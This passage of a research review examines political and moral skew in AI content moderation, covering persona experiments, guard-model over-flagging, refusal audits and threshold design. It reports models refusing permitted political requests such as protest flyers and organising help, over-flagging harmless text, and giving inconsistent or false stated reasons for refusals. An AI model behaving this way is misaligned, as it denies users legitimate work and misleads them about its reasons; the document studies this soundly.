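Three text models then judged 10,000 statements from a hate speech collection, and three models that also read images judged 458 memes. Personas barely changed average accuracy on the statements. Qwen2.5-32B scored 81.3 percent with personas and 80.8 percent without, and Llama-3.1-70B scored 78.3 and 78.0 percent. The clearest exception was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that reads images, whose accuracy on memes fell from 63.8 to 57.3 percent with personas.

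Accuracy stayed nearly stable even though the models changed how often they flagged statements. In the role of right-wing authoritarians, Llama-3.1-70B flagged 31.5 percent of the statements, and 51.1 percent of those flags were correct. In the role of left-wing libertarians, it flagged 36.7 percent, and 49.5 percent were correct. Per 10,000 statements, the second role produced about 520 more flags, about 210 of them correct and 310 wrong. The additional correct flags offset most of the additional errors, so accuracy dropped by only one point, from 78.9 to 77.9 percent, but the false-positive rate rose from about 20 to about 24 percent.

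Left-wing libertarian personas flagged the most content in five of the six models. Despite the "libertarian" label, they were usually stricter with hostile speech than the other personas.

### Attacks on the left and on the right

Civelli and colleagues also used 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups. People had labelled all of them hateful, so any post a model did not flag counted as a miss. The table gives the share that Llama-3.1-70B flagged when it was assigned left-wing and right-wing personas, followed by the odds ratios for all three text models.

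| Target of the attack | Left personas | Right personas | Odds ratio, Llama 70B | Odds ratio, Qwen 32B | Odds ratio, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 69.6% | 51.0% | 2.19 | 1.98 | 2.14 |
| Communists | 68.8% | 55.0% | 1.78 | 1.63 | 2.47 |
| Democrats | 64.9% | 49.0% | 1.93 | 1.24 | 1.71 |
| Left-wingers | 61.2% | 41.4% | 2.23 | 1.74 | 2.12 |
| Right-wingers | 63.1% | 75.9% | 0.54 | 0.78 | 1.76 |
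| Republicans | 55.5% | 68.0% | 0.59 | 0.78 | 1.54 |
| Conservatives | 53.9% | 61.6% | 0.73 | 0.74 | 1.77 |

The odds of a flag are the flagged share divided by the unflagged share. For attacks on liberals, the odds were 69.6 to 30.4 (2.29) with left personas and 51.0 to 49.0 (1.04) with right personas. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 2.2. A ratio above 1 means left personas flagged more of the attacks than right personas did.

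With the smallest model, left personas were stricter about every target. With the two larger models, personas on each side flagged more of the attacks on their own side. Civelli and colleagues suspect that this partisan reaction grows with model size. That is plausible, but they tested only three text models, and only two were from the same family.

The personas also disagreed much more about political posts than about hate speech in general. With Llama-3.1-70B, at least one persona dissented on 42 percent of the general statements and on 96 percent of the political posts. Because one dissenter among 400 personas was enough to count, the difference between the two percentages is more informative than how high they are.

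The 688 posts cover seven targets, with fewer than 100 posts per target on average. Hundreds of personas judged the same posts, so the ratios are precise for this collection but less certain for new posts. All the posts were hateful, so the ratios don't measure false positives.

The researchers recorded whom each post attacked but not the moral grounds for the attack. A post might attack communists in the name of liberty, or conservatives in the name of care. If right-wing personas are lenient with an attack on communists, the leniency may reflect indifference to the target or approval of the appeal to liberty, and the data cannot distinguish the two.

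### Persona and default behaviour

The odds ratios compare one role with another, so they don't measure the model's default behaviour, which is what a platform gets if it assigns no role. Llama-3.1-70B flagged 70 percent of the attacks on liberals in one role and 51 percent in the other. With no role, its rate might match either figure, fall between them, or fall outside that range.

Persona experiments therefore show how a prompt can change a model's verdicts, but not whether the model leans left or right without one. The researchers also chose extreme personas to maximize contrast, so an ordinary prompt would probably shift the verdicts less.

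The result still matters to anyone who writes moderation prompts. An operator might write "You moderate a forum for Christian families" only to describe the readers, but the model might treat it as a role. Yuan and colleagues found that instructions to favour a moral concern change a model's answers to a political questionnaire, and the persona experiment shows that a role can also change what a model flags. Neither group gave a moderator model a persona that valued authority or liberty above all, which would be the natural next experiment.

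An auditor who wants to measure a model's default behavior should use the platform's exact prompt. Testing how easily the model can be steered requires a second run on the same posts, with a different role assigned in the prompt.

### Seven systems and the same sentences

In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven systems without giving them personas. The systems were the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, the toxicity scorer Perspective, and the general models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. Newer models have since replaced several of these.

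The researchers generated more than 1.3 million sentences. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, each sentence combined "all" or "some", a group and a hateful phrase. Some also included a weak call for hostility or exclusion, or a strong call for harm. The sentences referred to the 125 groups by neutral names and by slurs. Two sentences could therefore form a matched pair that differed in only one component.

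Different systems gave the same sentences markedly different scores. Their scores were most consistent for attacks based on sexual orientation, race or gender, and least consistent for attacks based on education, interests or social class. Scores also varied widely for attacks on Christians and, as PsyPost reported, on "woke people". Mistral's moderation service was the most likely to classify a sentence as hate speech, while GPT-4o and Perspective gave the most moderate scores.

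Fasching and Lelkes also found that the systems draw the line between acceptable and hateful text in different places. Suppose, for example, that a platform's system scores an insult to teachers at 0.45, the insult with a call to exclude them at 0.65, and the insult with a call to hurt them at 0.90. It scores the same attacks on gamers at 0.25, 0.45 and 0.70. With a threshold of 0.60, the platform flags the call to exclude teachers but not the call to exclude gamers, so an attack on gamers has to be harsher to be flagged.

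Flag rates could differ between moral appeals because of the groups that posts mention. Posts about authority often mention police officers and parents, and posts about sanctity often mention religious groups. If a system's threshold for flagging a post depends on the group mentioned, flag rates will differ between moral appeals even when the appeal itself has no effect.

A million sentences from one template contain far less variety than a few thousand real posts, which include sarcasm, quotation and argument. Because every sentence in the test also contains a hateful phrase, the disagreements reflect how strict a system is with hostility and don't show how often it flags a harmless political opinion.

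### Flagged text that people would keep

Dai and colleagues report that an earlier audit, which used data from July 2024, found that moderation systems were more likely to wrongly flag text about identity groups.

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) extended such tests to four filters that developers use to remove text from training data and three guard models (Llama Guard 3, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard). The text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The comparison between groups used sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged.

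All three guard models flagged sentences that mention transgender people more often than sentences that mention cisgender people (those whose gender matches the one recorded at birth). The rates were 38.1 versus 21.5 percent for Llama Guard, 48.1 versus 33.0 percent for MD-Judge, and 68.3 versus 43.6 percent for Qwen3Guard. Llama Guard also flagged 95.9 percent of sentences about Central Americans, compared with 26.2 percent of sentences about people from other regions.

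Stranisci and colleagues call this over-flagging, but the rates do not separate harmless text from harmful text. One of the four filters is a plain list of sexual words, so its results give a rough check on what the sentences contained. It flagged 76.8 percent of the sentences about transgender people, 48.5 percent of those about cisgender people, and 99.3 percent of those about Central Americans. The sentences about Central Americans probably came from one narrow kind of web page. Some of the gap between groups may therefore come from the pages in the archive rather than from the word for the group.

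For the same study, two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decided whether they would remove each one, weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of removing it. They would have kept 91.3 percent of the sentences that guard models had flagged and 88.5 percent of those that filters had flagged. In one flagged sentence, a reviewer praised two characters, a young lesbian and a drag queen.

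Those percentages are not false-positive rates, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which filters and guard models disagreed, where mistakes are more likely. The students also did not apply a written policy, whereas each guard model has its own categories. When Llama Guard flagged a sentence that no filter had flagged, the reason was privacy or intellectual property more than two thirds of the time. A student may see no reason to remove a sentence that does break Llama Guard's rules on these topics. The two students agreed on 85 percent of their decisions.

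Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a category for "politically sensitive" text. On the sentences that no filter had flagged, this category made up 22.8 percent of the model's flags. A platform that uses the model with all its categories in effect has a rule against some political topics, even if its own policy allows them.

### Political false alarms in Taiwan

In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) tested guard models on requests and discussion titles from Taiwan. Their test set had 665 texts, a fifth of them unsafe. Automatic scorers picked out possibly harmful texts, then at least two people labelled each one, marking it as safe if it was merely controversial.

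Qwen3Guard labels each text safe, controversial or unsafe. In its strict mode, which counts controversial texts as flagged, it wrongly flagged 21 of the roughly 530 safe texts, a false-positive rate of 3.9 percent. Eighteen of the 21 were about politics. In one of them, a user asked a chatbot to speak as Taiwan's president and give a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine and its consequences for Taiwan. Counting only "unsafe" labels as flags cut the false-positive rate to about a third of the strict-mode rate.

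The 18 cases suggest that Qwen3Guard is too strict with politics, but Chu and colleagues do not say how many of the safe texts were political. If 100 were political, the model wrongly flagged 18 percent of them and 0.7 percent of the other safe texts. If 400 were, the rates were 4.5 and 2.3 percent, a much smaller difference.

The researchers then trained Llama Guard 3 on about 16,000 Taiwanese texts. After training, it found 94 percent of the unsafe texts, up from 56 percent, with a false-positive rate of 0.2 percent. It had an advantage over its rivals because its training and test texts came from the same collection and followed the same labelling rules.

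The Taiwanese results concern a topic rather than a moral value. The president's statement, for example, was supposed to be neutral and would have made no moral appeal. A skew against political topics can still look like a moral skew if people argue about politics mostly in terms of liberty and authority. In that case, the remedy would be to change how the model treats the topic.

### Comments that a model imagines as political

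Language models flag some harmless comments for no visible reason. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) mentions that GPT-3.5 Turbo called the comment "Yes you are." toxic. About half of the harmless comments that GPT-4o flagged contained no offensive words.

The researchers suspected that models fill in missing context. For each model, they collected up to 5,000 short comments that it had wrongly flagged and that contained no offensive words. They then asked the same model who was most likely to have written each comment, and in what situation. A separate program measured how closely the comment and the imagined situation each related to a topic such as politics.

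The researchers' index for a topic is the share of comments where the imagined situation is closer to the topic than the comment is, minus the share where it is further away. If the imagined situation were closer to politics in 70 percent of cases and further away in 30 percent, the index would be 0.4. The researchers calculated the index separately for comments the model wrongly flagged and comments it rightly left alone. If the index were 0.4 for the first group and 0.1 for the second, the difference of 0.3 would link politics specifically to the false alarms.

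Debate, conspiracy and politics showed strong positive differences in all three models tested (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B). Education showed a negative difference. When the models generated hypothetical situations for wrongly flagged comments, they also mentioned both American parties, Republicans more than Democrats.

The model wrote each imagined situation after its verdict, in answer to a different question, so the situation is not a record of how it reached that verdict. Wang and colleagues therefore also put topic cues before comments and found that the cues changed the false-positive rate, which is better evidence that topics affect verdicts. The models tested are old. GPT-4 Turbo made fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5 Turbo but had stronger associations, so a lower error rate in newer models would not prove that the associations are gone.

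Moral language could cue a model to infer a political context. "Show some respect" is harmless in most settings, but a model may flag it if it infers that the comment is part of a political quarrel. Nobody has measured whether appeals to authority or liberty lead models to infer a political context more often than appeals to care do. The method could test this, because it needs only a set of short, harmless comments with moral labels.

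### Refusing a request and flagging a post

A chatbot *refuses* when it declines a user's request, whereas a flag is a judgment about existing text. The same model can do both and treat the same words differently in each case. For example, it might decline to write a protest flyer because the flyer could endanger the user, but not flag the finished flyer when a platform asks whether it is harassment.

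In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) measured flags and refusals on the same 3,121 Wikipedia articles. The articles covered 421 social issues, including 20 topics that censors often remove from the Chinese web. The researchers submitted the text of each article to OpenAI's moderation service and recorded whether the service flagged it. They also asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat the text, and counted a response that declined as a refusal. They ran these tests regularly from the summer of 2025.

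| System | Measure | All articles | Topics sensitive in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | Flags | 2.4% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | Refusals | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5 | Refusals | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek, in English | Refusals | 2.5% | 31.4% |
| DeepSeek, in Chinese | Refusals | 2.7% | 30.5% |

Topics sensitive in China drew the most flags from OpenAI's moderation service and the most refusals from DeepSeek, but apparently for different reasons. The service usually cited violence, and it most often flagged articles on the one-child policy, purges of corrupt officials and peasant rebellions. In English, DeepSeek most often refused articles on freedom of speech and liberalism in China. Someone who saw only the topic rankings could conclude that both systems suppress the same speech.

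Violence accounted for 81.5 percent of the content the moderation service flagged. The service flagged a passage about the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter, and an article on human rights in Turkmenistan. This is the study's most useful result for moral appeals. The service flagged descriptions of injury even in neutral encyclopedia prose, which supports Cao and colleagues' suspicion about election posts.

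GPT-4.1 most often refused to repeat articles on American political figures, but this may not reflect political caution. About 70 percent of its refusals mentioned the length of the text, which is not a reason to flag content. Length may not have been the true reason either, since the model refused an article on the persecution of Uyghurs as too long to repeat after repeating more than 380 longer ones.

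The two measures are sometimes hard to separate. DeepSeek often returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer, which suggests that a separate filter had stopped the text. If so, the refusal was itself the result of a flag.

Results from a single run can also be misleading. GPT-4.1 did not refuse the article on anti-abortion movements in the regular tests, but when the researchers repeated the request 100 times, it refused 75 of them.

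### Criticism of governments

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) covers only refusals. The Board is an independent body of experts that rules on disputed content decisions by Meta. In March 2026 it asked ten models to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States have no such laws or rarely enforce them.

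The models refused 14 percent of the requests about the permissive places and 34 percent of those about the restrictive ones, although the requests came from Australia. They refused flyers more often than limericks. Refusal rates varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16 percent of the requests about the permissive places and 59 percent of those about the restrictive ones, Llama 4 Maverick refused 0 and 30 percent, and Grok 4 Fast refused none.

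The gap did not appear in every kind of political request. When the Board asked for a yes-or-no opinion, for example on whether to support a government, the models refused 41 percent of the time for both groups of places. They also refused nearly all requests for material about violence, at similar rates for both groups.

The reasons models gave were unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to write four of five flyers against President Erdogan of Turkey, once adding that its rule applied to "any political figure, regardless of country". But it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles.

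Restrictive laws may not explain the models' refusals. Taiwan protects political speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, perhaps because models associate it with disputes about China. The Board does not claim to know the cause, which could be the training data, deliberate rules or both.

The Board's study does not measure moderation. The Board wanted to study the models themselves, so it switched off the cloud providers' separate content filters, which are the part of the system that flags text.

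### Criticism and organising

The Board's flyers combine criticism with a call to gather. Research on censorship in China has found that censors often tolerate harsh criticism but remove posts that could bring people together. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) separated criticism from calls to gather to see whether chatbots make the same distinction.

The study used 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity on 18 policy topics. Each request either supported or opposed the government's position, and asked for help either with organising other people, say for a petition, or with something a person does alone, such as writing a statement. The requests came in sets of three that differed only in the names of the cities and the government, which were Chinese, foreign or fictional.

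Four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) refused 86.1 percent of the requests set in China, 24.0 percent of those set in other countries and 28.5 percent of those set in fictional places. Four American models refused 22.9, 0.0 and 0.3 percent in the same three categories. The American models also treated China differently, though much less so.

The table shows how the Chinese models' refusals depended on the activity, averaged over the three kinds of place.

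| | Acting alone | Organising others |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the government | 23.6% | 53.7% |
| Opposes the government | 41.7% | 65.7% |

Opposition to the government raised refusals by about 15 points, and organising raised them by 27. The models refused to help organise the government's supporters more often than they refused to help a lone critic. Organising without political content, such as for a community event, added only 8 points, so a general tendency to refuse help with organising does not explain the pattern.

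Liu and colleagues compared Chinese and American models as groups. The difference in refusals between the groups was 18 points larger for harmful political requests than for other harmful requests, but with four models in each group, a result of that size could easily be chance. The comparisons within each model are more convincing because the same model received nearly identical requests.

When the researchers put the requests to the Chinese models in Chinese rather than English, the gap between China and other countries shrank from 62 points to about 20. The models had partly replaced outright refusals with evasive answers, which made up 23 percent of the political answers in Chinese and 2 percent in English. An audit that counts only refusals would miss evasive answers.

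In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues gave the Chinese models the same requests and asked them only to classify how far each would help people organise. Three of the four models did so without refusing, and they correctly classified lone criticism as harmless in this respect 95 percent of the time. In the main experiment, the Chinese models had refused 42 percent of such requests. How often a model refuses to write something is therefore a poor guide to how it will classify the text in moderation.

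The fourth model, Doubao, declined to classify most of the requests about organising in China. A platform using it as a moderator would often get no verdict on such posts and would have to decide how to handle them.

### Criticism of rulers as a stand-in for liberty

Hardly any dataset has labels for liberty. Criticism of rulers overlaps with appeals to liberty, since protests against repressive governments often demand freedom. If it were an adequate substitute, the Board's 34 percent would be early evidence of a skew against liberty.

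The assumption fails first because people criticise rulers on every moral ground. A flyer may accuse a president of letting patients die (care), favouring his friends (fairness), selling out the country (loyalty), failing to keep order (authority) or disgracing a holy place (sanctity). The Board asked models for a flyer "critiquing" a leader but did not specify the grounds or record which ones the models chose.

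Many appeals to liberty do not criticise a ruler. Some concern employers, neighbours, landlords or parents, and others praise a government for cutting taxes or ending a curfew.

Liu and colleagues' experiment gives a stronger reason for doubt. The Chinese models' refusals rose by 62 points when "Washington" was changed to "Beijing" in a request, though this did not change the request's moral appeal. Whether a request involved organising also affected refusals, even when the organising supported the government. A study that measured liberty by criticism of rulers would count both effects as a skew against liberty.

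Suppose a model refuses 50 percent of requests that call on people to act and 10 percent of all others, regardless of the moral value they appeal to. If 60 percent of the liberty requests and 20 percent of the care requests call on people to act, the model refuses 34 percent of the liberty requests and 18 percent of the care requests. The 16-point gap arises entirely because more of the liberty requests call on people to act.

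A model may refuse to write about freedom for reasons that have little to do with liberty. The Board received responses from several models saying that a flyer could put people in danger, which is a concern about care. If that was the real reason, the same model might allow a post about freedom that someone else has already published.

A better test would also use a fictional city. An auditor could write harmless posts about one of the city's policies, without calls to organise, and vary the moral appeal and the attitude to the mayor separately. "The mayor of Riverton has no business telling us when to be home" criticises the mayor by appealing to liberty, and "The mayor of Riverton is leaving frightened kids to hide from the police" does so by appealing to care. "The mayor of Riverton gave us back the freedom to walk home when we like" appeals to liberty but praises the mayor. The auditor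 would submit the posts to the moderator model with the platform's policy and compare the flags. A model that flagged both liberty posts more often than their care counterparts would be skewed against liberty, while one that flagged only the two critical posts would be biased against criticism of the mayor.

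## Policies, thresholds and human review

A platform can change which posts a moderator model flags without retraining the model, by rewriting the policy, moving the threshold or sending more posts to human reviewers. Any of these changes can reduce a moral value skew or create one.

### One post under two rules

Suppose an opponent of the curfew writes, "This curfew makes us prisoners in our own town. Whoever votes for it is an enemy of freedom, and we will fight it until it is dead."

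If the policy is only "Do not post harmful speech", the model has to interpret "harmful". It might find harm in "enemy", which could stir up anger at councillors, or in "fight" and "dead". It might treat an attack on a curfew as harmful on the grounds that curfews protect children. It might also treat the post as ordinary politics. The policy allows all of these readings, so the verdict depends on the model's training.

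A narrower rule might read, "Flag posts that threaten a person with violence or use a slur. Do not flag criticism of laws, officials or political decisions, however harsh." The model can check the post against each part. The writer wants to kill the curfew, which is not a threat against a person. "Enemy of freedom" is an insult but not a slur, and the post criticises a law and the people who vote for it, so it should stay up.

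A version that appeals to care might read, "This curfew leaves frightened children hiding in the dark. Whoever votes for it has no heart, and we will fight it until it is dead." The narrow rule allows it for the same reasons. Under the vague rule, a model skewed toward care might allow this post and flag the other.

Precise rules can also favour some moral concerns. The exception above protects criticism of laws and officials, which is common in posts about liberty. A sanctity post that calls behaviour by the river "filthy" criticises neighbours, so the exception doesn't protect it in unclear cases. Before adopting a new wording, a platform can test matched posts for all six concerns under the old and new versions.

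### Whether models apply the stated rule

Better policy wording helps only if the model follows the policy. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* by giving four models the same texts under three separate rules. The appearance rule covers offensive wording, but not mild, joking or quoted uses. The intention rule covers texts whose author supports harm. The demonstration rule covers texts with usable instructions or details someone could copy.

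Existing datasets have no separate labels for these rules, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 score each text from 0 to 10 on six features, such as harmful themes and procedural steps. They then used fixed formulas to turn the scores into labels. For example, a text counted as breaking the demonstration rule if it scored above 3 for harmful themes and above 4 for either steps or vivid detail.

The most revealing texts break either the intention rule or the demonstration rule, but not both. The table shows how often each model judged these texts correctly under both rules. Random guessing would get both verdicts right 25 percent of the time, and a model that always gave the same verdict under both rules would never do so.

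| Dataset | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 25% | 29% | 28% | 31% |
| X-Sensitive | 34% | 39% | 22% | 29% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 47% | 53% | 38% | 24% |
| ToxicChat | 7% | 17% | 6% | 15% |

One user asked a chatbot how to kill a person and get away with it. The question breaks the intention rule but contains no instructions, yet Llama classified it as also breaking the rule against instructions. Models also over-applied the appearance rule. On Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites, they found 83 to 94 percent of the violations but flagged so many harmless comments that their overall accuracy was only 57 to 63 percent.

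Some of these errors may come from wrong labels. When five people checked 200 texts, their majority verdict matched the labels 84 percent of the time for intention and 98 percent for demonstration. If the label errors are independent, a perfect model would still match both labels only about 82 percent of the time, so label errors probably explain only part of the failure. Newer models have since replaced all four.

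Zhang and colleagues did not sort texts by moral appeal. If models treat an exception for political criticism the way they treated the exception for mild or joking language, they may flag the liberty post for the words "enemy" and "dead" even under the narrow rule.

### What more detail does to flag rates

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested policy wording on ModerationBench, their benchmark of 4,000 real posts from the social network Bluesky. The benchmark is split equally among random posts, posts that Bluesky had labelled for moderation, unlabelled posts that closely resemble the labelled ones, and posts from verified organisations. Two of the researchers judged every post, and a third settled disagreements.

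The models received the policy in four versions. The shortest had a one-sentence description of each kind of violation. The others added Bluesky's community guidelines, detailed rules on what counts as a violation, or both. People flagged 2.7 percent of the random posts. Models given only the short descriptions flagged far more. Adding detail roughly halved their flag rates and raised F1 scores by up to 25 percent. The four best models flagged roughly 3 to 5 percent with the full policy, as inferred from their precision and recall.

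The detailed rules had a larger effect than the guidelines, which explain the platform's principles. For some models, adding the guidelines to the detailed rules raised flag rates slightly. A platform that wants fewer false positives should therefore work on exceptions and definitions before statements of principle.

Several of those exceptions would protect the curfew post. The rules allow harsh political criticism, hyperbole without threatening intent, and crude language aimed at a situation instead of a person. The researchers assembled these rules from public documents, partly with the help of a language model. The rules are not Bluesky's internal ones, which are not public.

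A policy's exceptions affect a verdict only if the model takes them into account. When Gemma 4 labeled a post rude and Qwen 3.5 labeled it safe, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen more often cited the exceptions. Two researchers who reviewed such cases agreed on the better verdict only 40 percent of the time. About half of the 177 rules were never cited by either model, though models can use rules they do not cite.

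The random set contained fewer than 30 harmful posts, so small differences in F1 mean little. Models with the full policy flagged none of the posts from verified organisations, but news outlets and universities rarely post angry objections to measures such as curfews. The researchers also left bias to future work. Flag rates could fall mostly for care posts, which would increase the skew against liberty even as the average improved.

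Platforms can also show models past decisions instead of detailed rules. For Gemini 3.5, typical examples of each violation worked about as well as the full policy, with an F1 of 0.59 compared with 0.60. Examples chosen because they resembled the post under review worked much worse. Across ten models, the false-positive rate on random posts was 28.7 percent with similar examples and 13.6 percent with typical ones. Many of the errors were harmless posts that models called rude.

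*Case as Judge* (2026) proposes a related system in which a platform changes its policy by updating a library of past cases, without retraining. Such a library could preserve an old skew. If past moderators were too strict with posts about obedience, their decisions would become precedents for new decisions.

### Models built to read a policy

Several companies now offer moderator models that take a written policy as input, including OpenAI's two gpt-oss-safeguard models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025), these two models reason step by step before giving a label, and the operator can choose how much they reason.

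OpenAI tested its gpt-oss-safeguard models by supplying several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if it was right for all of them. CometAPI's *GPT-OSS-Safeguard* reports scores of 46.3 percent for the larger model and 43.6 percent for the smaller, compared with 43.2 percent for the general model gpt-5-thinking. Accuracy on each individual policy can be much higher than these scores. For example, if there were five policies and errors were independent, a model that was right 86 percent of the time on each would score about 47 percent.

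TechInformed reported that OpenAI recommends using light filters to decide which posts go to the reasoning model. These filters can introduce a skew even if the reasoning model has the same error rate for every kind of post. Suppose a filter passes on 10 percent of harmless liberty posts and 5 percent of harmless care posts, and the reasoning model wrongly flags a fifth of the harmless posts it receives of each kind. The final false-positive rates are then 2 percent for liberty posts and 1 percent for care posts.

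In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) describe a much smaller model, with 9 billion parameters. They trained it on contradictory examples so that it would learn to interpret policies instead of memorising one. They report that it equals or beats leading general models in seven areas, including hate speech and harassment, and takes less than a fifth of a second per post. They also cite research in which small changes to a prompt's wording made general models' decisions inconsistent.

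*Shieldstral* (2026) presents a 3-billion-parameter model that answers one yes-or-no question about each post, such as whether it promotes violence. An instruction sets how strict the model is. Its makers report an F1 of 91.3 percent on a test of unfamiliar policies. A language model wrote the test posts, each designed to fit one category but not the most similar one.

Real posts were harder for Shieldstral to classify. When Majumdar and colleagues gave it the Bluesky policy, it flagged 34 percent of the random posts, and only 7 percent of those flags were correct. This may be partly because they asked ten questions about each post and flagged it if any score passed 0.5. If each question wrongly flagged 4 percent of posts, independently of the others, the ten questions together would wrongly flag about a third.

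Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained on its own list of harms, adapted poorly to Bluesky's policy. Replacing the list with that policy cut the model's flag rate on random posts from 11.5 to 7.5 percent, but its F1 was still 0.24, compared with 0.44 for the general model it was built from. A platform that wants to reduce skew by rewording its policy should first check that its model responds to the wording.

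### One threshold, unequal error rates

Even when a model reads a written policy, its score is usually compared with a threshold to reach a decision, as *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes. Using the same threshold for everyone does not guarantee equal false-positive rates.

The table gives invented scores for ten harmless posts of each kind.

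| Appeal | Scores of ten harmless posts | Flagged above 0.60 | Flagged above 0.70 | Flagged above 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.15, 0.21, 0.28, 0.34, 0.43, 0.52, 0.72 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Authority | 0.09, 0.14, 0.20, 0.27, 0.35, 0.41, 0.49, 0.58, 0.66, 0.74 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Liberty | 0.11, 0.18, 0.26, 0.33, 0.42, 0.51, 0.63, 0.71, 0.78, 0.84 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

At a threshold of 0.60, the model wrongly flags four times as many liberty posts as care posts. Raising the threshold to 0.80 nearly removes the gap, but the platform then misses every violation that scores between 0.60 and 0.80.

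Fixed thresholds are common. According to Majumdar and colleagues, Bluesky's automatic system labels an image as self-harm if an outside classifier scores it at least 0.96, and as pornography if the score for sexual activity is at least 0.90. They point out that such a system misses obvious violations that score just below the threshold.

The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, uses the standard formula:

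threshold = cost of a wrong removal / (cost of a wrong removal + cost of a missed violation)

If a missed violation is five times as bad as a wrong removal, the threshold for removing a post is 1/6, or about 0.17. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 0.50. People who prioritize free expression will weigh these errors differently from people who prioritize protection from harm, and no test of accuracy can settle that disagreement. This calculation also requires scores that match real probabilities. If liberty posts that score 0.60 break the policy less often than care posts with the same score, using one threshold for both applies a stricter standard to liberty posts.

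### Separate thresholds by moral appeal

With the scores in the table, a platform could set thresholds of 0.60 for care, 0.70 for authority and 0.80 for liberty. It would then flag one in ten of the harmless posts in each group.

The case for setting separate thresholds for different moral values is strongest when the scores themselves are wrong. If matched pairs show that liberty wording adds 0.15 to a score when nothing else changes, a higher threshold for liberty cancels a known error. The platform can apply it the same day, without new training data. Moderation is not uniform now either, since existing systems apply different standards to different target groups.

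The objections are serious. The most practical is that the platform would need a moral label for every post at the moment of decision, not just for a test sample. Annotators and models often get these labels wrong, and the main corpora have none for liberty. If a labeller mistook the liberty posts in the table for authority posts, their threshold would be 0.70, and the model would flag three of them instead of one. A post that appeals to both liberty and care has no obvious threshold.

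Unequal scores can also arise without bias, for example if the harmless posts about liberty use harsher wording. Separate thresholds would then create a skew instead of removing one, because fairness measures conflict.

A separate threshold for liberty can also treat viewpoints unequally. If most opponents of the curfew argue from liberty and most supporters from care, a threshold of 0.80 for liberty is more lenient toward opponents. Supporters could fairly complain that equally hostile posts from their side are removed at lower scores. Writers would learn to exploit the difference by adding a line about freedom to a threat.

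Separate thresholds therefore look like a poor permanent remedy. Clearer policy wording or retraining can correct the scores without the need to label every new post. In the meantime, the platform could send every post that scores between 0.60 and 0.80 to a reviewer, whatever its moral appeal. Of the posts in the table, reviewers would receive three liberty posts, two authority posts and one care post, and the model would flag only one post without review.

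### When to send a post to a person

Reviewers can read only a small share of posts, so a platform needs a rule for choosing which ones. Many systems use the model's confidence, sending a post to review when its score is close to 0.5. Yadav tested whether these are the posts people disagree about.

The test used 142,658 news-site comments, each labeled with the share of raters who had called it toxic. An unnamed commercial model scored them for about $0.000025 each. Its uncertainty was almost unrelated to human disagreement, with a correlation of −0.04. When a comment from the most disputed quarter was compared with one from the rest, the model was more uncertain about the disputed one only 46 percent of the time, slightly below chance. The model gave one sarcastic comment about women a 0.96 probability of being toxic, but only 40 percent of raters called it toxic.

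A correlation of −0.04 is too weak to show that the model is generally most confident where people disagree, though it was in some cases. On a smaller set of 435 comments, the model's uncertainty correctly flagged the disputed ones 56 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for Perspective, a toxicity scorer trained on the same collection. The problem is therefore not universal, but a platform that relies on a general model's confidence may never show its reviewers some of the most contested posts.

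Asking the model several narrower questions worked better. Yadav had it judge six kinds of toxicity, such as threats and insults, and measured how uncertain its answers were across them. This measure picked out the disputed comment 75 percent of the time. On a hate-speech dataset from another source, it did so only 52 percent of the time, so the questions have to suit the content.

Disputed posts are not always the best use of a reviewer's time. Yadav compares three costs, where *p* is the probability that a post is toxic:

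- leaving the post up costs 5*p*
- removing it costs 1 − *p*
- sending it to a reviewer costs 0.5

Review has the lowest expected loss when *p* is between 0.1 and 0.5. Its advantage is greatest at about 0.17, where either automatic action has an expected loss of 0.83. At 0.5, review has no advantage over removal, even though people are evenly divided.

With these costs, selecting posts for review by the model's own confidence worked better than using the six questions. This was partly luck, because the model overestimated toxicity so much that a score of 0.5 corresponded to a real rate of about 0.24, not far from 0.17. With corrected scores or different costs, a platform could not count on the same result. Yadav recommends using corrected probabilities to calculate the expected cost directly.

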